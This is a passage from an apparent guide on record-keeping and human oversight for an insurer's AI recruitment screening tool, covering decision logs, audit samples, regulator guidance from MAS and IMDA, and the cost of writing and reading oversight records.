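If an applicant whom the insurer rejected in December claims in court that nobody read her application, the insurer could produce a log entry showing that Finch opened it at 10:42, saw the full text, and decided at 10:51 for a reason she wrote down. The insurer would also need to show that Finch had the training and authority to decide otherwise, which Uber failed to show for its reviewers in the Dutch case. It should therefore keep dated training records and old versions of the oversight record.

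An auditor would be more interested in whether the arrangement works in general. She might ask for:

- a random sample of cases, including some where the recruiter overruled the tool
- the results of the planted-error tests, and what the insurer did about them
- every change to the tool's settings and permissions, with the approval for each
- proof that the fallback test took place.

She should also check whether each project in the register works as described and whether each AI product on the company's software invoices is in the register.

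Under the November 2025 draft of MAS's guidelines, an institution's documents about how it develops its AI should allow an independent reviewer or auditor to understand the work and potentially replicate the results, according to Mondaq. A language model may give a different answer when the same input is rerun, so a company should store the original output as well as the input and the version. Mondaq also advises firms to document why they considered a control proportionate, because regulators may ask. The insurer's note on why it rejected sample checks is an example.

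Good records can embarrass a company, and a manager might prefer not to write down the estimate of 36 wrong rejections a year because a claimant's lawyer could use it against the insurer. But without an estimate, the insurer would find it hard to argue that it had chosen its safeguards carefully. The estimate does more damage if the insurer never acts on it, so the deadline for retraining the recruiters matters as much as the number.

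### The cost of records nobody reads

Most teams need three to five hours to write a record under the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, once they have the information. At four hours each, records for 200 projects would take 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If 170 are low-risk uses such as proofreading, the company can give each of those a line in the register and write full oversight records for the other 30, which would take 120 hours.

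Logs take less work to create but more to read. IMDA notes that agents act at machine speed and that companies struggle to extract useful findings from so many logs. It suggests sorting alerts by priority, so that staff review minor ones at a scheduled time, while a serious one halts the agent until a person has assessed it.

An unread log can be worse for a company than no log. Suppose the screening tool's log shows from January that the tool is rejecting nearly everyone with a career break, but nobody reads the log until June. The log hasn't helped the applicants, and the insurer has stored their personal data for months and can't claim that it had no way of knowing about the rejections.

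Each record should have a named reader and a date. For the screening tool, the compliance officer reads 20 cases a quarter, which takes less than two hours at five minutes each. Once a year, the owner can ask what decisions people based on each field. If nobody used a field and no law or contract requires it, the insurer can drop it.
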